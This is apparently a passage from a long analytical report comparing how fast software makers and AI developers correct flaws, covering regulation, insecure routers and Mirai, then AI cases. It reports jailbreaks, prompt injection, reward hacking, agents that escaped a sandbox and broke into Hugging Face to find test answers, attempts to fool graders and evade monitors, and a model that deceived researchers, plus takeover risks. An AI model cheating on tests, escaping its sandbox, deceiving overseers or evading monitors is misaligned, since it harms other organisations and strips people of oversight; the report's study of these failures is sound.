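Governments paid for some of the underlying research. A 1972 study for the US Air Force described buffer overflows. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supported StackGuard, a 1998 compiler that detected many stack overflows before they could do harm, and later CHERI, a design for processors that check memory access. But address randomisation owes much to PaX, a volunteer project for Linux.

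Regulators also acted before there were any general rules for software. In August 2002 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Microsoft over its claims about the security of Passport, its online login service. The settlement required a security programme and outside audits for up to 20 years. Campaigners had filed their complaint in July 2001, before Gates's memo, and the settlement came seven months after the memo.

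The US government's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy concluded that market forces alone had not been enough to spread good security practices. It proposed making software firms liable when they fail to take reasonable precautions, but Congress had not passed such a law when the administration left office in January 2025. The strategy's conclusion fits the record of breaches and neglected patches, but the government was also arguing for more power to intervene.

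The European Union has gone further with its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most hardware and software with a digital connection. From 11 September 2026, makers will have 24 hours to report a vulnerability once they learn that attackers are using it. From 11 December 2027, they must design products securely, sell none with known exploitable flaws, and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. The largest fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher, so a device maker with €200 million in annual sales could be fined up to 7.5% of that amount.

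Most of the progress in Windows, browsers and phones came before any law set detailed security requirements for them, so these duties cannot explain it. Service Pack 2 dates from 2004, Chrome's sandbox from 2008 and site isolation from 2018. Google also began favouring memory-safe languages before the White House encouraged programmers to use them, and Android's memory flaws had fallen steeply by 2024.

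Governments had already played a part in the improvement as customers, research funders and prosecutors. Healey (2024) writes in *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Defensibility and Deterrence* that mandatory rules now drive more security work, and warns that trends in security data show only correlation. If products improve after 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the Act achieved and how much the makers would have done anyway.

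### Home routers, cameras and firewalls

Markets where makers face weaker outside pressure are the closest available test of what competition does by itself. Home routers are a good example because many brands compete fiercely on price and, for most of the product's history, no law set security standards. If competition were enough to make products secure, routers should be among the safest products on sale.

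In its *Home Router Security Report* (2020), the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE examined the software of 127 router models from seven makers. It found that 46 of them (36%) had received no security update in the previous year, and many still contained flaws that had been public for years. Most of the routers ran Linux, so fixes often already existed, but the makers hadn't passed them on.

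Connected cameras show why. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over as many as 600,000 devices, mainly cameras, video recorders and routers, by trying about 60 common factory usernames and passwords. In October its operators used some of them to flood Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, which made Twitter, Netflix and other sites hard to reach. The camera owners lost almost nothing, and most never knew. Varian described the same externality with home computers.

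A maker could cheaply give each camera its own password and print it on the label. But customers weren't asking for this, and it would have protected Dyn rather than the maker's own buyers. California required such passwords or an equivalent from 2020, and Britain banned shared default passwords on consumer devices in April 2024, nearly eight years after Mirai. Some makers had changed earlier, but governments evidently didn't expect the market to make the rest follow.

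AVM, whose Fritz!Box routers are popular in Germany, did best in the Fraunhofer report. In early 2014, criminals broke into Fritz!Boxes and used them to make expensive international calls, which were billed to the owners. AVM released updates for dozens of models within weeks, and later versions could install updates automatically. Here the harm fell on customers, who knew which company had made their router. AVM also charged more than many rivals and already had a good reputation, so the fraud can't fully explain why it did better.

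Publication alone did not affect every maker in the same way. In November 2024, D-Link declined to fix a critical flaw that researchers had found in some of its old storage devices, more than 60,000 of which appeared to be reachable online. D-Link no longer supported the devices, so it advised owners to replace them. A maker in this position may even gain a sale if the owner buys the replacement from it.

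Attackers still find basic mistakes in network edge devices, even though the business customers who buy them have security staff and write contracts. A firewall exploit costs a small fraction of the price of an iPhone exploit. In January 2024, attackers exploited zero-days in remote-access equipment made by Ivanti, an American software company, and CISA told federal agencies to disconnect the affected products within 48 hours. That April, Ivanti's chief executive promised to overhaul how the company built software, a promise that expert buyers had evidently not obtained before the attacks. Gates had made a similar promise 22 years earlier, also after widespread attacks.

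The comparison with phones is imperfect. A router may sell for less than a tenth of the price of a phone, leaving its maker less money for security. Firewall makers don't have that constraint, but they must support equipment that customers are reluctant to switch off. Researchers and regulators also intervened in the router market, including through FTC cases against ASUS and D-Link. The result is more striking because routers stayed weak despite some outside help.

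### Conditions that recur

Four conditions seem to matter in these cases: someone suffers visible harm, people can trace it to a product, the maker loses money or reputation as a result, and the maker can afford a remedy.

| Case | Visible harm | Traceable to the maker | Maker bore a loss | Affordable remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 2001–04 | Worms disrupted companies | Yes | Partly, through reputation and large customers | Yes |
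| Fritz!Box, 2014 | Owners' phone bills | Yes | Yes, through its brand | Yes |
| Chrome and Spectre, 2018 | Published attack, little known harm | Partly, since the cause was in processors | Partly, through use of the web | Yes, with more memory |
| Cameras and Mirai, 2016 | Other people's websites | Hardly, for the owners | Very little | Yes |
| Memory errors in operating systems before 2015 | Repeated attacks | Yes | Partly | Only partial ones |

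The cameras are the most informative case because a cheap fix existed and the attack was famous, but the maker had little to lose. With memory errors, by contrast, Microsoft and others had reasons to act and did harden their code, but they had no suitable language to replace C and C++ in an operating system.

Five well-known cases can't establish a general law, since markets may also have prevented disasters that nobody heard about. Chrome is a partial exception to the first condition, because researchers showed what an attack could do before criminals used it widely. It may be the most hopeful case in the table, but it required independent researchers who could find the flaw, were free to publish it, and could demonstrate it convincingly to a firm rich enough to respond.

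## How fast have AI developers corrected flaws so far?

Independent researchers have been publishing flaws in AI models since before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the firms behind the leading models have enough money to act on these findings. Unlike Microsoft in 2001, they can repair a flaw for most customers at once, because most customers use the models over the internet, on the developer's own computers. This almost eliminates patch lag, except for models that anyone can download, since the developer can't recall the copies.

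Discovery lag and remedy lag remain. A developer can withdraw a bad update within days and still have no fix for the general weakness behind it, just as fixing one buffer overflow doesn't prevent others. The approximate dates for five known flaws are as follows.

| Flaw | First public report | First fix | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | April 2025, by users | Within five days of release | Update withdrawn, but flattery persists in other models |
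| Answering misuse requests | December 2022, by users | Within weeks, one trick at a time | Much harder to obtain in some fields, still possible |
| Prompt injection | September 2022 | 2024, by training models to rank instructions | No complete remedy |
| Cheating on tests | 2016 | Repairs to individual tests | Present in all leading models |
| Agents exceeding their authority | September 2024, a minor case | July 2026, after a real attack | Tighter isolation, with new weaknesses still turning up |

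### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and GPT-4o was its default model, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version praised almost any idea from users and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

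OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to how the company trains its models. During training, several signals score the model's replies, and the model becomes more likely to write replies that score well. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so the new signal weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

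The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of customers who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but the company had no specific test for it before a release. It decided to trust the customers, and their approval helped lead it to release the flawed update.

Customers got OpenAI to roll back an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints, including that the model supported delusions. This is the clearest case here of a market correcting a flaw without a regulator or attacker having to act first. But the flaw was obvious to anyone who chatted with the model for a few minutes. If the update had made ChatGPT only slightly more agreeable, many users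 would probably have enjoyed it and said nothing.

### Requests that a model should refuse

Within days of ChatGPT's release, users were publishing ways to make it answer requests it had been trained to refuse, a practice called jailbreaking. Developers blocked individual tricks, and users found others.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, compared two models released six months apart in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Its testers took about 10 minutes to find a general way past the older model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours for the newer one, a roughly 40-fold increase. The time testers need measures the difficulty of an attack much more directly than the price of an exploit does.

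The Institute's testers still got past the safeguards of every system they examined. Seven hours is the time it took to find a method, and someone who copies one needs far less. The gains were largest where developers had worked hardest, so they may not extend to other kinds of misuse.

Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards against the use of its models to make biological weapons in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because its own published policy called for them. Few customers asked for these safeguards, which sometimes block legitimate scientific questions, and nobody is known to have made a biological weapon with a chatbot. Governments were already testing models and drafting rules, so the decision wasn't free of outside influence. It is still the best example in the AI record of a developer spending money to prevent a harm that had not yet occurred.

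Such gains can also be lost. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, had become worse at resisting jailbreaks. The finding comes from the system card (a developer's safety report), which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI recovered part of the loss by adjusting what the models refuse.

### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

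*Prompt injection* is an attack that hides instructions in something a model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. The programmer Simon Willison named it in September 2022, shortly after others publicly demonstrated it.

Log4j had a similar weakness because it treated text in log entries as commands, but its maintainers could remove that feature. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a hostile web page as a single stream of text. Its developers can't remove its ability to follow instructions in ordinary language without ruining the product, because that ability is what people pay for.

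In 2024, OpenAI began training models to give the developer's instructions priority over text from elsewhere. This makes attacks fail more often, but some can still succeed. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a stricter design that keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that plans the work, but a system built this way can't do everything an ordinary assistant can. Developers also fix individual flaws. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft how a single email could make its Copilot assistant leak a company's data, and Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers by May.

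OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The company has a strong commercial reason to want a solution, because it sells *agents*, AI systems that browse, read and act for their users over many steps. But like the makers of operating systems before Rust, it lacks a tool that would solve the problem.

### Models that cheat on tests

*Reward hacking* happens when a model finds a way to score well without doing the task the score was meant to measure. In an example OpenAI published in 2016, a program playing a boat-racing game collected points by driving in circles and never finished the race.

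Training risks rewarding a model for cheating on its tests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it exactly and received full marks, so training made the model more likely to do something similar again. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has observed, but that reward hacking occurs in all current leading models. The problem can persist despite these patches because fixing one test doesn't remove a model's tendency to cheat.

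In early 2025, programmers complained that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet occasionally wrote code that passed their particular tests and did little else. Three months later, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4 models did this about two-thirds less often, by its own measurements. Customers who pay for working code and don't get it have a strong reason to complain or leave.

Outsiders did not see the cheating that occurred during OpenAI's internal training. When the company reviewed its records after July 2026, it found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind one of its research models. The models had also sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs to fool the automated graders, though OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers.

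### Ten weeks of warnings

That research model was the main one involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing the model's hacking skills in a sandbox, with some safeguards switched off to measure its full ability. In July 2026, its agents and others running GPT-5.6 Sol escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

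OpenAI had reported a milder case in September 2024. During a hacking test with a broken component, its o1 model got the answer by using a part of the testing system that the designers had mistakenly left open. OpenAI called the behaviour benign but said it had elements of power seeking. Warnings of this kind came faster in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
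| 8 May | One with an impossible task tried to break out through a shared software service | Training went on |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw part of it, but the activity continued |
| 27 June | Their activity set off a security alert | Staff investigated and let the test run |
| 4–5 July | They overloaded the shared service, which crashed | Staff shut it down, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
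| 8 July | They got out again through a different flaw | No response |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July |

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, began containing the agents and went public the next day. That was 73 days after the first attempted breakout and 55 days after staff saw agents on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some early signs could have led to a quicker response.

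Part of the cause was that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have been impossible. The agents left each other notes on an improvised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that had learned never to give up kept looking for other ways to score.

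METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the results. About 1,200 agents took part in the message board. According to METR's post, reproduced by beSpacific (2026), the investigators had three people at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They looked mostly at one week in July, so their check on OpenAI's account of the earlier months is limited.

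The behaviour changed little between May and July, but OpenAI responded more strongly as the consequences grew. It continued the work after the unauthorised internet access. It spent two days on repairs after a crash disrupted its own systems, and it paused training for two weeks after an attack on another company that became public. This comparison is stronger evidence than one between different flaws, because the developer, the flaw and much of the available remedy stayed the same.

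OpenAI points out that the main model was a prototype it never meant to release. In the company's early experiments, the instructions and controls around its commercial products made agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. This is OpenAI's own estimate, made after the event. Agents also exceeded their instructions in ordinary research work. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* reports the Australian prime minister's account of an agent that was looking up health spending on 18 June and gained access to four government systems. OpenAI told Australia almost three months later.

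### Pauses, and a model that stayed on the shelf

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the July attack, and its largest planned run was still on hold when the company announced the pause in August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no figure.

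According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR said that Anthropic had reported similar incidents, in which agents escaped sandboxes to cheat, and METR had recorded dozens more across the major AI companies. Anthropic wrote in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

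OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days. It began around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and became public on 25 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that a few hours earlier OpenAI had disclosed other incidents from the summer, in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case, they reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet.

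OpenAI had cut the models off from the internet by the time training resumed on 1 October, 128 days after its staff first saw agents online without permission. This remedy applies the old principle of least privilege, but it means the models can no longer practise on the live web while they train.

OpenAI first set its own agents to break out of the new environment. They succeeded in several ways, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and OpenAI says it repaired the flaws they found. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's programmers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without knowing it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. The same article says METR and Redwood had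 found further weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its tasks. OpenAI found the flaw before customers did and gave up a product because of it, as the optimistic argument predicts. But an agent that ignores its limits is a poor product for businesses, and OpenAI made the decision under pressure from lawmakers, two months after the Hugging Face attack. In *Managing frontier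 AI risk* (2026), OpenAI dates the stricter requirements from that incident.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out seven weeks later, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI had faulted the cancelled model partly for how it told users about its work. GPT-6.2's system card says it performs much like September's GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Because that comparison is with the September model, GPT-6.2 may still be better than the one OpenAI cancelled.

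### Do the conditions from software predict the speed?

Applied to AI, the conditions that recurred in software are whether users saw the flaw, whether it cost the developer money, and whether a fix existed.

| Case | Users saw it | Cost to the developer | Remedy existed | Speed of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering update | Yes | Complaints and the risk of losing users | Yes, the old version | Five days |
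| Cheating in customers' code | Yes | Dissatisfied paying customers | Partly | Large reduction in about three months |
| Agents escaping, before the July attack | No | Little until the crash | Yes, tighter isolation | Two months of partial repairs |
| Agents escaping, after the attack | Outsiders did | Pauses and a cancelled release | Yes | Containment at once, offline training in ten weeks |
| Biological misuse | Hardly ever | Indirect | Partly | About 40 times more effort in six months |
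| Prompt injection | Seldom | Limits what agents can safely sell | No complete one | Unsolved after four years |

The pattern mostly holds, except for biological misuse. Developers improved their safeguards against it quickly, even though users had not complained and there was no known attack. Their own commitments and government attention seem to explain this better than sales do. Developers have a financial motive to fix prompt injection, but that motive has limited effect when no remedy exists.

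Six rows are too few to support a rule, and whoever fills in the table already knows how each case ended, which makes it easy to judge the conditions generously. The cost column is especially uncertain because no developer has published what any of these flaws cost it. The conditions also leave out severity. The fastest correction was to a chatbot's tone, while agents that could break into other companies went uncorrected for ten weeks.

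### Automated repair of ten known failures

AI tools might shorten the time between finding a flaw and fixing it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study, AI agents tried to train ten flaws out of other models. These included flattery, deception, cheating on tests, and vulnerability to prompt injection and jailbreaks.

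Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault at once. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model on one processor, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see one another's results, and a run lasted up to 48 hours. The score for each test was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

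A model that rises from 60% to 70% has closed a quarter of its gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five tests. That mean is zero if the model fails to improve on any test, so a method couldn't succeed by improving only one.

The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents never saw, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvements were partial, and in two comparisons on flattery the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, and the agents overtook the best human idea for each fault after about six hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours and no chance to revise, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with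 $150 for a researcher.

In a further trial that came closer to commercial use, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and brought its score on an automated audit to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

Monitors also caught the agents trying to cheat 39 times among 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and they expect more determined cheats could manipulate the evaluation.

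Chen and colleagues chose the ten faults because researchers had already identified them and built public tests for them. They acknowledge that an automated researcher has nothing to improve without a test. OpenAI was in roughly that position in April 2025, when it had discussed flattery but had no test for it in its release process. The study is therefore good evidence that remedy lag could shrink for faults people can measure, but almost no evidence about discovery lag. Chen and colleagues also warn that some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment take far longer than 30 minutes.

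Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Much alignment research calls for judgement that is hard to check, so automated work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if the AIs doing the research aren't sabotaging it. A developer could then release a misaligned model in the belief that it had been fixed. The objection is weaker against the Anthropic study, which measured success with tests set in advance, but it applies to faults for which nobody has written a test.

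### Flaws that nobody has listed

Every case above is a flaw that somebody found. Suppose developers create ten flaws in a year, users notice five of them within a week, and the other five stay hidden. The average discovery lag among known flaws would be under a week. That average would be the same if 50 flaws stayed hidden, so a record of quick corrections cannot show how many flaws remain undiscovered.

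Events in 2026 suggest that the list was short partly because few people had looked. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records of past activity and eventually told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, which most of them presumably had not known about. UA.News reports that the UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of its hacking trials with OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents.

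Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many flaws searchers have missed. If one team finds 30 flaws in a model, a second team finds 20, and 10 are on both lists, the second team has found a third of the first team's flaws. Its 20 are therefore probably about a third of the total, which would be 60. The two teams have found 40 different flaws between them, so about 20 remain.

That estimate depends on the flaws being about equally easy to find and on the teams searching independently. AI models can break the first assumption, which ordinary programs seldom do. According to its system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. If a model had another 100 flaws that appeared only when it did not detect a test, both teams would miss all of them, and the estimate would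 still be 60.

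## Would a lag as long as software's be tolerable for advanced AI?

A hidden flaw can do harm until it is found and fixed. Software users have tolerated waits of several years for individual flaws and several decades for memory safety. Whether similar waits would be tolerable for AI depends largely on how much harm a flaw does each year, so people who agree about the length of the lag can still disagree about whether it is tolerable.

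### The cost of waiting

Suppose an uncorrected flaw initially does harm at a rate of *h* a year, measured in money, injuries or anything else that can be added up. If the rate never changes, the flaw does *h* × *L* of harm over a lag of *L* years, so a six-year lag leads to six times as much harm as a one-year lag.

Now suppose the rate doubles every *D* years, because people use the flawed system for more tasks or because newer versions with the same flaw can do more. The total is then

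*h* × (2^(*L*/*D*) − 1) × *D* / ln 2

where ln 2 is about 0.693. If harm doubles every year, a six-year lag costs (64 − 1)/0.693, or about 91 times the initial yearly rate. The table gives totals in the same unit.

| Yearly harm | Two-year lag | Six-year lag | Twenty-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| Doubles every ten years | 2.1 | 7.4 | 43 |
| Doubles every year | 4.3 | 91 | 1.5 million |

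With yearly doubling, the last year accounts for just over half of the 91, so correcting the flaw one year sooner would roughly halve the damage. If harm doubled every two years instead, the damage would fall even further, to a six-year total of 20.

Nobody knows *h* or *D* for any alignment flaw. The formula also leaves out partial repairs and customers who stop using a product that hurts them, which both reduce the total. Harm can't double indefinitely because the amount that can be damaged is limited, so the 1.5 million figure mainly shows that yearly doubling couldn't last for 20 years.

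Some losses, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI systems, can't be added up like this because nobody could recover from them. If the chance of such a loss is 1% a year, the chance of avoiding it is 98% over two years, 94% over six, and 82% over twenty. If the yearly chance starts at 1% and doubles every year, it reaches 32% in the sixth year, and the chance of avoiding the loss for all six years is only 49%. If the yearly chance stays at 0.01%, the chance of avoiding the loss for twenty years is 99.8%.

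The 1% is only an illustration. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that published probabilities of an AI catastrophe are just forecasters' personal judgements, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise theory to calculate from. That is a good reason to distrust any single figure, including a reassuringly low one.

### How much AI changes during a lag

Researchers can measure how fast AI's abilities grow, but not how fast harm from its flaws grows. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The tasks are mostly in software and AI engineering. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, compared with 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out earlier in 2025.

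METR's doubling time depends on where the trend starts:

| Trend measured since | Time for the horizon to double | Doublings in six years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 11 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 17 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 25 |

Later in 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each estimated that the horizon was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would double 18 times in six years, which is how long Rust took to get from its first stable version to Android.

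All these estimates are rough. When METR changed its set of tasks for the January update, the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. Human experts had timed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and METR estimated the times for the rest. It has since warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the newest models are harder to place on the trend.

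Forecasters disagree about future growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. But a METR researcher wrote in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that her month-old forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

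The 18 doublings are not a forecast. They would multiply the time horizon by about 262,000, taking Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 700 years of full-time work. Nobody could test such a claim, and there is no good reason to expect an exponential trend to continue for that long. A time horizon also doesn't measure harm, since an AI system that can work on a task for ten times as long doesn't necessarily do ten times the damage when it goes wrong. With four months as *D* in the harm formula, a six-year lag would cause total harm of 126,000 times the initial rate, but there is no evidence that harm grows that fast.

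The 18 doublings do show that six years is a long time relative to the pace of AI progress. A memory error in a phone gave an attacker much the same control of it in 2021 as in 2015, so the fix still suited the problem when it arrived. If AI developers took six years to spread a fix for an alignment flaw, they would be applying it to systems very different from those in which they found the flaw. The newer systems would be doing work that nobody would have given the older ones, and the tests that had shown the fix to work might no longer be good evidence that it does. This is a problem even at METR's slowest rate, which gives 11 doublings. A two-month lag would cover about half a doubling.

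### Why the lag may be bearable, or shrink

Narayanan and Kapoor think the speed of AI research matters much less than these figures suggest. They separate inventing a method, building a useful product from it, and getting people to change how they work, and they argue that each step has its own speed limit. In their view, AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use, so harm should grow at the speed of adoption.

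They have evidence that adoption is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. Of about 50 uses of machine learning they examined that make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime, most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. More complex systems are hard to check in advance. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

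Adoption can also be shallow. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Use has surely grown since then, but Narayanan and Kapoor's historical comparison doesn't depend on that survey. Electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. In Persuasion's July 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected AI's effects to take "decades, not months or years".

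If he is right, the harm from a flaw may double only every ten years or so. Total harm over a six-year lag would then be 7.4 times the initial yearly harm, not much more than the 6 times it would be if the harm didn't grow at all.

Gradual deployment also gives developers a chance to find flaws while few people depend on the system. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could let them drive in only slightly harder conditions at each stage. Once a developer finds a flaw, patch lag is short if the model runs on the developer's own computers.

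AI may also shorten the other two lags. Narayanan and Kapoor expect powerful AI tools to help defenders more than attackers in many cases, since defenders can search their own systems first. Anthropic's model found a flaw in OpenBSD that had gone undiscovered for 27 years, and better tools could have found it much sooner. Anthropic's automated researchers reduced ten known alignment faults in models within days. If tools like these keep improving, corrections will take less time than software's history suggests.

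A final reason for optimism is that people can protect whatever an AI system might damage, even if nobody fixes the flaw. Email filters, for example, protect against fraudulent messages regardless of who or what wrote them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call this resilience and consider it the most neglected defence against AI risks. In the harm formula, resilience makes *h* smaller, so a long lag does less harm.

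### Why waiting may be too dangerous

The optimistic case relies on trial and error. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) agrees that trial and error works well in most technical fields, and that we would probably survive advanced AI if it worked there too. He concludes that the danger lies mostly in cases where it fails, and describes several ways that could happen.

People reward the absence of visible problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The programmers soon stop their programs from reporting errors, and the customers are no better off. He thinks AI developers do something similar when they train models on people's ratings. A model can earn a good rating by doing well or by making mistakes that people overlook, so the training fixes some problems and makes the rest harder to see.

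GPT-4o's flattery is a mild example, since users' thumbs-up ratings rewarded agreeable answers. But it also counts against Wentworth's argument, because users noticed the flattery within days. The argument applies best to faults that raters can't recognise.

Developers may also fail to ask the right question. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the home. The design works, and people copy it all over the world before anyone asks whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Tests of the generator would not have revealed the danger, because it worked as promised.

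Some harm also takes too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run better, and laboratory tests didn't reveal the damage it would do to people over decades of use. By the time the evidence was clear, lead had been in the air for a long time. This is an uncomfortable example for anyone who trusts markets, because the product satisfied its buyers while the harm spread to everyone.

These examples show that trial and error can fail, but not how often it will. Feedback also comes in degrees, and researchers can sometimes design a small experiment that reveals a slow or hidden problem sooner.

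Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers can learn from mistakes in a system too weak to overpower them, but that after a serious mistake in a system strong enough to overpower them, nobody would be in a position to learn. Methods developed on weak systems would therefore have to work the first time on a strong one, in conditions developers haven't been able to test. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't retrieve to repair.

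Software never posed this problem. After even the worst worms, programmers were still there to write the patch.

Developers may still learn useful things before the critical attempt, just as engineers catch many faults by testing space probes. The value of practice on weaker AI systems depends on whether stronger ones behave similarly, which nobody can know in advance. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a reply to Wentworth, considers starting with a moderately powerful AI that usually accepts correction and improving it carefully until it always does. Its author still thinks trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

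Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects to succeed, but not at the current speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called on the industry to slow down. He thinks this would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them for such faults would have taught researchers little. He now believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would use the time to improve alignment and testing and understand what happens inside models.

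His immediate worry is a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, such a group might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't explain how he reached that estimate, and he has a financial interest in rules that would also bind his competitors. But if he is even roughly right, a correction that took one year could come too late, and Android's six years would be far too long.

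Amodei also argues that commercial pressure is not enough. He wrote that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom", although he hopes companies can also compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (late November 2026), he proposed legislation to require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast companies may use AI to improve AI.

### The disagreement about speed

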